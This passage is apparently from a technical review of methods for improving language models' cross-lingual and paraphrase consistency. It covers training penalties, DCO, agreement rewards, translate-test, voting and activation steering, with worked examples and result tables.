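XTUNE then adds two penalties to the usual training loss. Let P be the model's probabilities for the original input and Q its probabilities for the altered one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the sum of P(k) × log(P(k)/Q(k)) over all possible predictions k. It is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. The first penalty is

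R₁ = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), summed over the training examples.

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" 80% and "Sydney" 20% on the original question, but 50% each on the altered one. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.193 + 0.223 = 0.416. The penalty would be zero if the model gave Sydney 80% on both questions, so only the ordinary loss, which uses the gold answer, trains the model to prefer Canberra.

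The second penalty ties the model to an earlier copy of itself. Zheng and colleagues first fine-tune a model with R₁ and freeze it. They then train again on the original and altered examples together, adding

R₂ = KL(frozen model's prediction ‖ new model's prediction), summed over both kinds of example.

The full loss is the ordinary loss + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

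R₂ is useful because translated extractive examples often have no usable gold answer. Translation changes the answer's position in the passage, and span projection doesn't always find it. R₁ doesn't help here because the original and translated passages have different numbers of tokens, so their positions don't match. With R₂, both models read the same translated passage, so their predictions can be compared token by token. The frozen model's prediction, including any mistakes, replaces the missing gold answer.

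The table compares the penalties with simply adding the altered examples to the training set. The scores are F1 on *MLQA* for the smaller version of XLM-R, which scored 65.0% without alterations.

| Alteration | Examples added | R₁ only | R₂ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword sampling | 64.7% | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 64.2% | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Code-switching | 63.8% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| Machine translation | 67.8% | not applicable | 68.7% |

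Adding the altered examples to the training data helped only when they were translations, while the penalties helped with every type of alteration. With R₁, random noise produced a gain of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for code-switching, even though noise contains no information about other languages. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the model less sensitive to small changes in general, and less from connecting languages.

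Without translated data, the full method raised the same model's F1 from 71.9% to 73.9% on XQuAD and from 55.4% to 61.2% on TyDi QA. The TyDi QA gain may be slightly overstated, because Zheng and colleagues used its English test questions to choose their settings. They report accuracy and F1 but not how often answers to variants matched, so the gains show better transfer between languages but don't directly measure consistency.

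### Learning to check a paraphrase

Choi tried a more explicit approach on the English multiple-choice questions of RoParQ. Each training example contains a question and a paraphrase. Choi instructed the model to restate the question in its own words, check that the same option is still correct, and then answer. The table shows XParaCon converted back into the average standard deviation of accuracy across three wordings, so a lower figure means more consistent performance.

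| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 points | 16.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
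| Qwen3 4B, maths | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The spread fell in five of the six cases, and accuracy rose in five. In maths, Llama became more consistent and less accurate, while Mistral did the opposite.

Choi had selected questions that the original Llama answered inconsistently, so almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent. Choi did not use the other two models to select questions, and their spreads changed by at most two points.

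During testing, the fine-tuned models also received a prompt with instructions to paraphrase the question and check their answer, while the original models received an ordinary prompt. Some of the gain may come from these instructions alone, which Choi could have tested by giving them to the original models.

Training on faulty paraphrases could also teach a model to ignore differences that matter. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tries to prevent this for short answers by giving the paraphrasing model the gold answer and requiring every paraphrase to have exactly that answer.

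### Combining the probabilities of two languages

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, extend the idea to large language models. They begin with a frozen copy of the model, ρ. Let x₁ be a question in one language and y₁ a possible answer, and let x₂ and y₂ be their translations. The new model π should minimise

KL(π(· | x₁) ‖ ρ(· | x₁)) − β₁ × average of log ρ(y₂ | x₂),

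where the average is over the answers that π gives. The first term keeps π close to the original model. The second rewards answers that the original model considered probable in the other language, and β₁ sets how much this counts. There is a matching expression with β₂ for the second language. Liu and colleagues call this penalized consistency optimization (PCO). If translation is one-to-one, the best possible model is

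π*(y₁ | x₁) ∝ ρ(y₁ | x₁) × ρ(y₂ | x₂)^β₁.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the new model multiplies the two languages' probabilities. Suppose the original model gives Canberra 80% and Sydney 20% in English, but 40% and 60% in Hindi. The products are 0.32 and 0.12, so the new model gives Canberra 73% in both languages. When the two languages disagree, the new model favors the answer that the original model gave with more confidence, whether or not it is right. If the original model had given Canberra only 20% in English and 60% in Hindi, the new model would give it 27% in both, and the Hindi answer would change from correct to wrong.

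Minimising PCO directly is expensive because the model has to write new answers throughout training. Direct consistency optimization (DCO) avoids this by adjusting the model's raw score for each candidate answer to match

log ρ(y₁ | x₁) + β₁ log ρ(y₂ | x₂).

DCO needs no gold answers, but it does need translated questions with lists of candidate answers.

Liu and colleagues trained models on MMMLU in 12 languages at once. RankC measures how similarly a model ranks the options in two languages.

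| Model | RankC | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.6 → 79.2 | 72.5% → 76.5% | 58.1% → 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 → 70.3 | 57.3% → 64.8% | 45.8% → 53.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 80.1 | 70.1% → 71.0% | 62.3% → 64.8% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 → 77.5 | 59.8% → 60.3% | 52.9% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76.1 → 78.8 | 76.6% → 77.0% | 67.3% → 68.6% |

An older method, CALM, trains the model to give the majority answer across languages. It raised RankC by at most 4.2 points and lowered Llama's accuracy outside English by 5.0 points. Liu and colleagues attribute these results to near-random votes from languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, but they left both languages out of this experiment.

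They attribute DCO's accuracy gains to models' tendency to be unsure when they are wrong, which makes wrong answers count for less in the product. For Qwen2.5 14B, the entropy of the answer probabilities averaged 0.98 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones, where higher entropy means the model is less sure.

Some of the gain may also come from learning the test format. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same model on just 390 microeconomics questions, and its accuracy on college maths outside English rose from 37.5% to 49.9%. They describe this as knowledge transfer from English, but the model could also have improved by learning to answer with the right letter in languages where it had been bad at doing so.

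DCO can also greatly reduce accuracy when one language is weak. With equal weights, pairing English with Yoruba raised RankC from 45.7 to 57.2 but lowered English accuracy by 15.9 points and Yoruba accuracy by 1.2. If the model had only been unsure in Yoruba, its Yoruba probabilities would have had little influence on English. A strong preference for one answer letter could explain the drop in English accuracy, although Liu and colleagues didn't test for this.

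Changing the weights solved most of the problem. With a weight of 0.1 for English and 10 for Yoruba, English accuracy rose by 3.0 points and Yoruba by 1.4, while RankC reached 51.7. For Swahili, the same weights turned an English loss of 4.8 points into a slight gain and raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2. To set the weights, developers need to know which language is more reliable, and they can check this on a small set of questions with gold answers.

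### Rewarding agreement without gold answers

DCO compares probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, let the model write out its reasoning and answer freely. Their method starts from English maths problems without solutions. The model translates each problem into ten other languages, answers every version 32 times, and receives a reward for each answer y:

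reward = log q(y),

where q(y) is the share of answers equal to y in a chosen comparison group. The group can be the model's answers in the same language, in English, or in all languages combined. In the English version, q never falls below 0.01, which keeps the reward finite.

Suppose a model answers A in two languages and B in a third, and always repeats itself within a language. The rewards are then:

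| Comparison group | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0 | 0 |
| English, if its answer is A | 0 | −4.6 |
| English, if its answer is B | −4.6 | 0 |
| All three languages | −0.41 | −1.10 |

If A is wrong and B is correct, the combined version still rewards A more than B, so it favours replacing the only correct answer with the common error. The English version spreads the correct answer to the other languages if the English answer is B, and otherwise penalises B even more heavily. Comparing answers within each language does not push the model to change any of them.

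The model is trained on this reward with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model always answers B in the third language, all its samples there earn the same reward, so training doesn't change the answer. But if it answers A one time in ten, A's share across all languages is 70% and B's is 30%. A then earns the higher reward, and training gradually makes it more common.

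Agreement between answers in different languages is a useful guide to correctness only if right answers match more often than wrong ones. This is likely in maths, where a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. It is less certain for factual questions, because the same misconception can be common in several languages. Elhady and colleagues tested only reasoning problems, mostly in maths, so their results may not carry over to factual questions.

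The table gives average accuracy on MGSM in 11 languages, including English. For comparison, the third column shows a method by Yong and colleagues (2025) that fine-tunes the model on English reasoning and never compares languages.

| Model | Before training | English reasoning | Agreement, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 33.1% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.2% | 55.9% | 59.3% |
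| Qwen2.5 14B | 55.2% | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Rewarding agreement gave the best average at every model size, though it beat training on English reasoning by only 1.3 to 3.4 points. But the models trained on English reasoning tended to reason in English whatever the language of the question, and they used about three times as many tokens as the models rewarded for agreement.

The choice of comparison group mattered most for the 7B model. Its average rose by 4.6 points when training rewarded agreement within each language, by 16.8 when it rewarded agreement with English, and by 15.4 when it rewarded agreement across all languages. For the 1.5B model, the corresponding gains were 5.6, 7.3 and 7.8 points, so most of its improvement didn't require comparison between languages.

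The starting scores look too low. Elhady and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 7B at 49.2% in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues measured it at 83.6% on a Chinese version of GSM8K, the test that MGSM's problems come from. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain a 34-point difference. The prompt or scoring program may have caused correct answers to be missed before training. If so, part of the reported gain would come from the model learning to present answers in the expected way.

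The method also lowered accuracy in some cases. The 7B model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the 1.5B model fell from 52.4% to 50.3% in English. Poor self-translation could contribute to the loss in Swahili. If the model mistranslates a problem in a way that changes the correct answer, it is still rewarded for giving the answer to the English problem.

### Four methods on the same facts

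von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, provide the most direct comparison. Their dataset contains 58,807 facts from Wikidata, written as multiple-choice questions in 12 languages, including Swahili and Bengali. An early version had a serious flaw. Without reading the question, one could pick the option that most often appeared as a correct answer elsewhere and be right 70% of the time. This shortcut works equally well in every language, so a model that used it would have seemed highly consistent. New wrong options reduced its success rate to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

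They trained two models of 7 billion parameters: OLMo 2, whose training text was mostly English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. Besides DCO, they compared three methods that use different information:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on the gold answer in each language separately.
- CM-Align uses the model's English behaviour as the guide for other languages.
- Their own version of GRPO rewards correct answers across all 12 languages together.

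For each set of 12 answers, the last method gives 1 point per correct answer, 0 for choosing a wrong option and −0.5 for writing something that isn't an option. It adds 1 point if all 12 are correct. If there were only three languages, the answers A, A and B would score 1 point if B is right, and three correct answers would score 4. Three identical wrong answers would score 0, so the method doesn't reward the model for giving the same wrong answer in every language.

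The table shows the starting scores and the change after training, in percentage points. Accuracy is for the nine languages with the most resources. Free answers come from KLAR, another factual test, where the models answer without seeing any options.

| Model and method | Accuracy on PolyFact | Right in all 12 languages | Consistently wrong in all 12 | Free answers, trained languages | Free answers, new languages |
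|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 before training | 46.7% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 24.6% | 13.3% |
| SFT | +4.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.3 | −0.3 |
| DCO | +0.9 | +4.7 | +2.6 | +6.3 | +4.0 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 | +2.6 | +0.1 | +11.8 | +8.9 |
| GRPO | +2.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 54.2% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47.7% | 35.8% |
| SFT | +6.9 | +3.4 | −0.2 | +2.8 | +4.1 |
| DCO | +5.2 | +6.5 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
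| CM-Align | +2.9 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +5.6 | +3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +9.4 | +8.2 |

SFT gave the best accuracy on the familiar type of question, and DCO gave the largest gains in consistency. DCO's gains didn't carry over to free answers on Qwen, but partly did on OLMo. GRPO was best for free answers on Qwen. CM-Align was best for them on OLMo, probably because OLMo was trained mostly on English, which makes English a more useful guide for it.

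GRPO's bonus for getting all 12 languages right had little visible effect on OLMo. The share of facts that OLMo got right in every language rose by 0.2 points, or about four of the 2,039 test questions. OLMo rarely got all 12 right to begin with, so it would seldom have received the bonus during training.

Some of the gains in free answers come from fixing incoherent or wrong-language output, which matters to users but doesn't show that the model can recall more facts. Von Rad and colleagues found that OLMo's main problem before training was incoherent output, such as random numbers or the word "what", and that fixing this accounted for most of GRPO's improvement. In other cases, the model found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong language, such as "London" instead of the Spanish "Londres".

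All four methods lowered Qwen's accuracy on the harder Global-MMLU, by 0.4 to 2.0 points in the better-resourced languages and 0.5 to 3.2 in the others. Further training on parallel text from translated TED talks also lowered its free-answer accuracy, by 8.8 points in the trained languages and 12.0 in the new ones.

### When only consistency improves

A model can become more consistent by repeating correct answers in more languages, repeating errors in more languages, or both. DCO increased the share of facts that OLMo answered consistently in all 12 languages by 7.3 percentage points, but 2.6 points of that gain came from facts it now got wrong in every language. For Qwen, consistent errors accounted for less of the gain, 1.3 of 7.8 points.

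A model's overall consistency score can rise without its answers improving. After GRPO training, OLMo's RankC on Global-MMLU rose by 3.3 points while its accuracy hardly changed, and von Rad and colleagues count this as a benefit. But the share of questions it got right in every language rose by only 0.2 points, while the share it got consistently wrong rose by 1.5. These changes involve very few questions, but they give no reason to think that users would get better answers.

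If a model makes the same mistake in every language, developers can find it with an English test, and speakers of different languages at least receive the same information. But consistent errors remove the warning that disagreement between variants gives. A person who asks in two languages and gets "Canberra" and "Sydney" knows to check, whereas a person who gets "Sydney" twice may become more confident in the wrong answer. For most purposes, then, greater consistency is of little use unless accuracy also rises, and it doesn't justify the 16 points of English accuracy that DCO lost with Yoruba.

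When gold answers are available, developers can reward correctness more than agreement. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this for changes in option order. Its reward is mainly +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus λ if the answer matches the one given in another order and minus λ if it doesn't. As long as λ is below 1, a right answer without a match (1 − λ) gets a higher reward than a wrong answer with one (−1 + λ).

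### Answers that should differ by place

Training for agreement could also remove differences that are correct. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example "What is the emergency number?" A model that has learned to give its English answer in every language may tell a Korean speaker in Seoul to call 911.

The researchers applied four methods of bringing languages closer together to Gemma 3 12B. They tested the resulting models in six languages on Global-MMLU, where answers should be the same in every language, and on BLEND, a test of everyday local knowledge. They removed place names from the BLEND questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

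All four methods raised the average on Global-MMLU, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered it on BLEND. Training the model to reply in the language of the question caused the largest loss on BLEND, 3.4 points, while adding 1.9 points on Global-MMLU. The weakest method only shifted the model's internal numbers towards those for English, without any training. It also lowered the BLEND score, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the losses.

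Part of this loss is debatable. BLEND counted Spain's answer as correct for questions in Spanish, but the emergency number is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico. A model that no longer defaults to Spain's answer for every question in Spanish isn't necessarily worse. However, Han and colleagues also found that the three trained models chose British or American answers more often for questions in other languages, which is much harder to defend.

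Some of the local knowledge remained. Han and colleagues calculated how the model's activations changed when a question named the place, then added that difference to the activations for questions that didn't. For the model trained on translated instructions, this raised the BLEND score from 46.9% to 48.1% and lowered Global-MMLU by only 0.1 points. The models with the strongest alignment recovered less.

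Han and colleagues didn't test DCO or the newer reinforcement methods, but the methods' formulas indicate which ones carry this risk. With equal weights, DCO gives both languages the same probabilities for every question it trains on, including those whose answers should differ. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate cultural differences. Rewarding agreement across all languages has the same problem. PolyFact's reward compares each answer with a gold answer for that language, so developers could supply a different emergency number for each language. Methods without gold answers need more carefully chosen training questions, which should either cover facts that are the same everywhere or name the country in every version.

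## Reducing the gap when the question is answered

Most people who use a model can't retrain it, but they can translate the question before asking it, or ask several versions and compare the answers. Those who run the model on their own computers can also alter its internal calculations.

### Translating the question into English

Translate-test translates the user's input into English and the answer back into the user's language, and either translation can lose information. Translation software may turn "¿Dónde nació Juan Gris?", about the Spanish painter, into a question about someone called John Gray. A question about the Spanish idiom "estar en la luna" (to be lost in thought) makes little sense once the idiom has become "to be on the moon". In extractive question answering, the system also has to find the English answer in the original passage.

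*MLQA* located the English answer in the original passage using the translation system's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each English word is linked to each word of the original. For each candidate span in the original passage, recall was the share of the English answer's weight that fell inside the span, and precision was the share of the span's weight that came from the English answer. The program chose the span with the highest F1. The table compares the results with those of XLM, a predecessor of XLM-R that answered without translation.

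| Language | F1 with translate-test | F1 of XLM |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Vietnamese | 58.2% | 61.4% |
| German | 57.9% | 62.2% |
| Chinese | 44.2% | 61.1% |
| Arabic | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Hindi | 23.8% | 48.8% |

The translation system had no attention weights for Hindi, so the researchers translated the English answer back into Hindi, where it might not match any words in the passage.

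*XTREME* reports much better results for translate-test, with an F1 of 76.3% on XQuAD and 72.9% on MLQA, compared with 76.6% and 71.6% for XLM-R answering directly. But it scored the answers in English, so these figures exclude any errors in mapping them back to the original language. Much of the loss in the earlier experiment probably came from that step, although the two studies also used different translation systems.

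Large language models write their answers, so there is usually no span to find. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, compared translation with direct answering for 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They wrote 2,147 questions from Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Half of the source articles existed in very many languages, and the other half in only one. For example, a Hungarian question from the first group asks which Chinese province has Kunming as its capital, and a Vietnamese question from the second asks which city the commune of Đăk Rơ Wa belongs to.

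Translating questions on widely covered topics into English improved the scores of most models in most languages. For questions on local topics, models generally did better with the original question, which fits the evidence that models recall a fact more easily when a name keeps its familiar spelling. Translation also did not make up for missing knowledge. When asked directly, GPT-4o scored 90.2 on the widely covered topics and only 37.6 on the local ones, on a scale that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

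Jiang and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. On widely covered topics, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 13 points with the original questions and 6 after translation. On local topics, the differences were 50 and 48 points, so a model's stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether its answer about a local topic is correct in either language.

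Translating only part of the input may work better. *Beyond English* (2025) compared translating the whole prompt, translating nothing and translating selected parts, such as the passage, and found that selective translation consistently did best. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) examines how to decide whether to translate each question. In one of its baselines, the model answers first and then reports whether it understood the question's language. In another, it can call a translation tool when it is unsure of the meaning.

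Many reasoning models switch to English without being told to. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), GPT-OSS 20B wrote 93% to 100% of its reasoning in English on translated competition maths problems. Asking such a model directly is therefore similar to translate-test, except that the original question remains in the prompt.

Reasoning in English usually helps. *DeepSEA* (2026), a test for Southeast Asian languages, found that models were more accurate when they were prompted and told to reason in English rather than in the language of the question, especially for languages with little training text. The difference was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) also found an advantage for English, but some errors arose when models translated the question themselves. The researchers think that reasoning in the original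 language would probably have avoided these errors.

### Voting on the answer

Instead of relying on one version of a question, a user can ask several and take the most common answer. Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tested this on school maths problems with 12 open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied three things:

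- **Order of examples.** The prompt contained four worked examples, in eight different orders.
- **Phrasing.** The model rewrote the problem to make it easier for itself, then solved it. Four ways of doing this, plus the original, gave five answers.
- **Language.** The vote used eight of MGSM's 11 languages, leaving out Bengali, Swahili and Telugu because of low scores.

The combined vote used 19 answers, since two of the 21 came from identical English prompts.

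In one problem, a student named Kimo has three one-hour classes on each of three days a week and two two-hour classes on each of two days. The correct number of class hours over 16 weeks is (3 × 3 + 2 × 4) × 16 = 272. Qwen2.5 72B answered 272 in nine languages, 160 in English and 112 in Bengali. In English it counted 10 hours a week instead of 17. Among the eight languages used for voting, 272 wins by seven votes to one, so the vote corrects the English answer.

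The table gives accuracy on MGSM, with a single answer to the English problem for comparison. The last row averages all 12 models.

| Model | One English answer | Order vote | Phrasing vote | Language vote | All 19 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6% | 92.0% | 93.2% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 86.0% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
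| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 93.2% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Average | 88.3% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

The phrasing vote gained 3.2 points on average. The full vote, which uses all 19 answers, gained only half a point more, or about one of MGSM's 250 problems. The full vote takes about 20 calls to the model, while the phrasing vote takes about six, including one to rewrite the problem. For most purposes, the extra calls are hardly worth it.

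Some of the gain probably comes from averaging out random errors, which repeating the same question would also do. Lai and colleagues checked this for the language vote by comparing it with the same number of answers to the English problem. The language vote did better for the Qwen models and generally worse for the Llama models. They didn't report the same check for phrasing, so it is unclear how much the rewriting itself contributed.

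The language vote appears to help someone who asks in Swahili far more, raising Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 16.4% to 92.8%, but nearly all of this gain comes from having a good English translation, since the English version alone gives 91.6%. A real user would depend on translation software instead of MGSM's professional translators, and a mistake in the first translation could spread to every other version.

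Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If there are two possible answers and the model has a 60% chance of getting each variant right, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time with five variants and 81% with 19. If the chance is 40%, these figures fall to 32% and 19%, so adding variants makes the majority less accurate. Voting also can't correct an error that the model makes on every variant.

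Maths problems also suit voting because numbers are easier to compare than free-text answers in different languages.

### Several wordings in one prompt

Lauriola and colleagues avoid the vote by giving the model the user's question with five equivalent ones and asking for a single answer. The extra questions contain no new facts, but they may clarify what the user wants. The researchers first tried this in English with equivalent questions from two existing collections, QR and PopQA-TP. Human annotators judged the QR answers, and the researchers scored the PopQA-TP answers by exact match.

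| Model | QR | PopQA-TP | Semantic Coherence on PopQA-TP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 78.5% → 81.1% | 16.7% → 20.3% | 53.2 → 81.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.7% → 84.4% | 15.7% → 17.4% | 81.4 → 84.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 68.8% → 71.8% | 5.0% → 5.1% | 43.5 → 61.7 |
| Smaug 72B | 83.6% → 72.3% | 13.9% → 18.4% | 54.5 → 76.0 |

Accuracy rose in seven of the eight cases, but Smaug lost 11 points on QR. Lauriola and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that some of those questions were in Smaug's training data.

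The coherence gains come partly from the test's design. All five test questions in a group came with the same five extra questions, so the prompts were mostly identical and similar answers were to be expected. In ordinary use, two people who word a question differently might well get different extra questions.

Mixtral's errors also became more consistent. Out of 5,518 groups, the number with a mixture of right and wrong answers fell from 868 to 263. The number answered correctly throughout rose from 621 to 1,059, but the number answered wrongly throughout also rose, from 4,029 to 4,196. The same happened to a smaller extent with Phi-3 and Smaug. The method was still worthwhile for Mixtral because it added many more fully correct groups than fully wrong ones.

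Real users don't supply equivalent versions of their questions, so a system has to find or generate them. Lauriola and colleagues built a search engine over 38 million stored questions and compared it with having Mixtral write the equivalent questions. On 500 questions, Mixtral's accuracy was 73.5% without equivalent questions, 79.3% with retrieved ones and 78.0% with ones it had written in a separate call. Accuracy was 75.3% when Mixtral was prompted to generate them and answer in the same call.

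The retrieved questions may have done slightly better by chance or because they contain useful hints. For "is it dangerous to eat expired yogurt?", the search returned "How long after the expiration date is yogurt safe?", which is a different question but directs the model to relevant information. Adding translations to the prompt, the multilingual counterpart of this method, narrowed the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not work between Hebrew and Indonesian.

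### Correcting a mixed-language question inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used activations to study questions that mix English with another language. A mixed question is anchored in English if its activations are closer to those for the English version of the question than to those for the version in the other language, and anchored in the other language if the reverse is true.

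To measure this, they average the activations over the question's tokens and calculate the cosine with the averages for the two unmixed versions. Even unrelated questions can have a high cosine, so each value s is adjusted by the average for unrelated English questions, μ:

adjusted similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ).

Anchor bias is the adjusted similarity to the English version minus the adjusted similarity to the version in the other language, averaged over the upper half of the layers. Suppose a mixed English-Korean question has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the English version and 0.8 with the Korean version, and μ is 0.6. The adjusted values are 0.75 and 0.5, so the anchor bias is +0.25, towards English.

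They applied this to questions from CodeMixQA in nine language pairs. The table averages ten models.

| Form of the question | Anchor bias | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | | 14.8% |
| English grammar with foreign words | +0.25 | 11.3% |
| Foreign grammar with English words | −0.32 | 8.7% |
| Other language | | 6.7% |

Park and colleagues attribute the shift in anchoring mainly to grammar. But the questions with English grammar also contained more English, 59% of tokens compared with 40% in the others. When the researchers compared only questions with a similar share of English, a clear difference in anchoring remained in two models. A further test showed that the language of the words determines which way a question leans, and the grammar affects how far it leans. The lower F1 could also have other causes, such as unfamiliar spellings of names.

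Their correction method, CANVAS, moves the activations towards English:

1. It labels each token as English, foreign or neutral.
2. The model reads the question once. In the last 30% of the layers, CANVAS averages the activations of the English tokens. This average is the canvas, c.
3. It estimates how far the question leans towards the other language and sets a strength α, which is higher for a stronger lean.
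4. The model reads the question again, and CANVAS replaces the activation h of each foreign token with (1 − α)h + αc.
5. The model writes its answer.

With α = 0.6, for example, a foreign token keeps 40% of its own activation and takes 60% from the canvas. The text of the question doesn't change.

CANVAS raised average F1 in all 13 models tested, by between 0.1 and 1.7 points. The mean gain was 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 for a control that moved the activations in a random direction. Questions with foreign grammar gained most, about 1.3 points on average. F1 on these questions had fallen by about 6 points in the ten models above, so CANVAS typically recovered around a fifth of the loss. Its best result was with Qwen3.6 35B, which had lost 7.9 points and regained 3.6.

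The correct answers were in English, so moving the activations towards English might have helped only by encouraging the model to answer in the right language. To test this, Park and colleagues required one model to answer in Korean or Spanish. It still gained 0.4 to 0.5 points.

CANVAS also raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about real mixed-language conversations, by an average of 2.6 points for conversations in two languages and 1.1 points for those in three. But on the Indonesian-English conversations, the four models averaged only 24.3% even with CANVAS, little better than guessing among five options.

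### Cost and access

| Method | Extra work per question | Access needed | Change of form it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate-test | Translating the question and the answer | Text only | Language |
| Voting | About 5 to 19 further calls | Text only | Wording, language, order of examples |
| Several wordings in one prompt | A search or one further call, and a longer prompt | Text only | Wording |
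| CANVAS | About 13% more time | Activations | Mixed languages |

CANVAS takes the least computation to run but has the narrowest use, because it needs a model whose activations the user can alter. This rules out commercial models offered only through a website or programming interface. Users of those models could ask them to rewrite a mixed question in English before answering it, but Park and colleagues' main comparison doesn't show whether that would work better than CANVAS.

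When a model handles the language of a question poorly, translation is the sensible first choice if the topic is widely known. If the question is about a local person or place, the original name should stay in the prompt. Voting is more useful when the model's answers vary and a wrong answer would be serious enough to justify several calls.

None of these studies tested typing errors or stray characters, for which question repair and worked examples have helped little at best.
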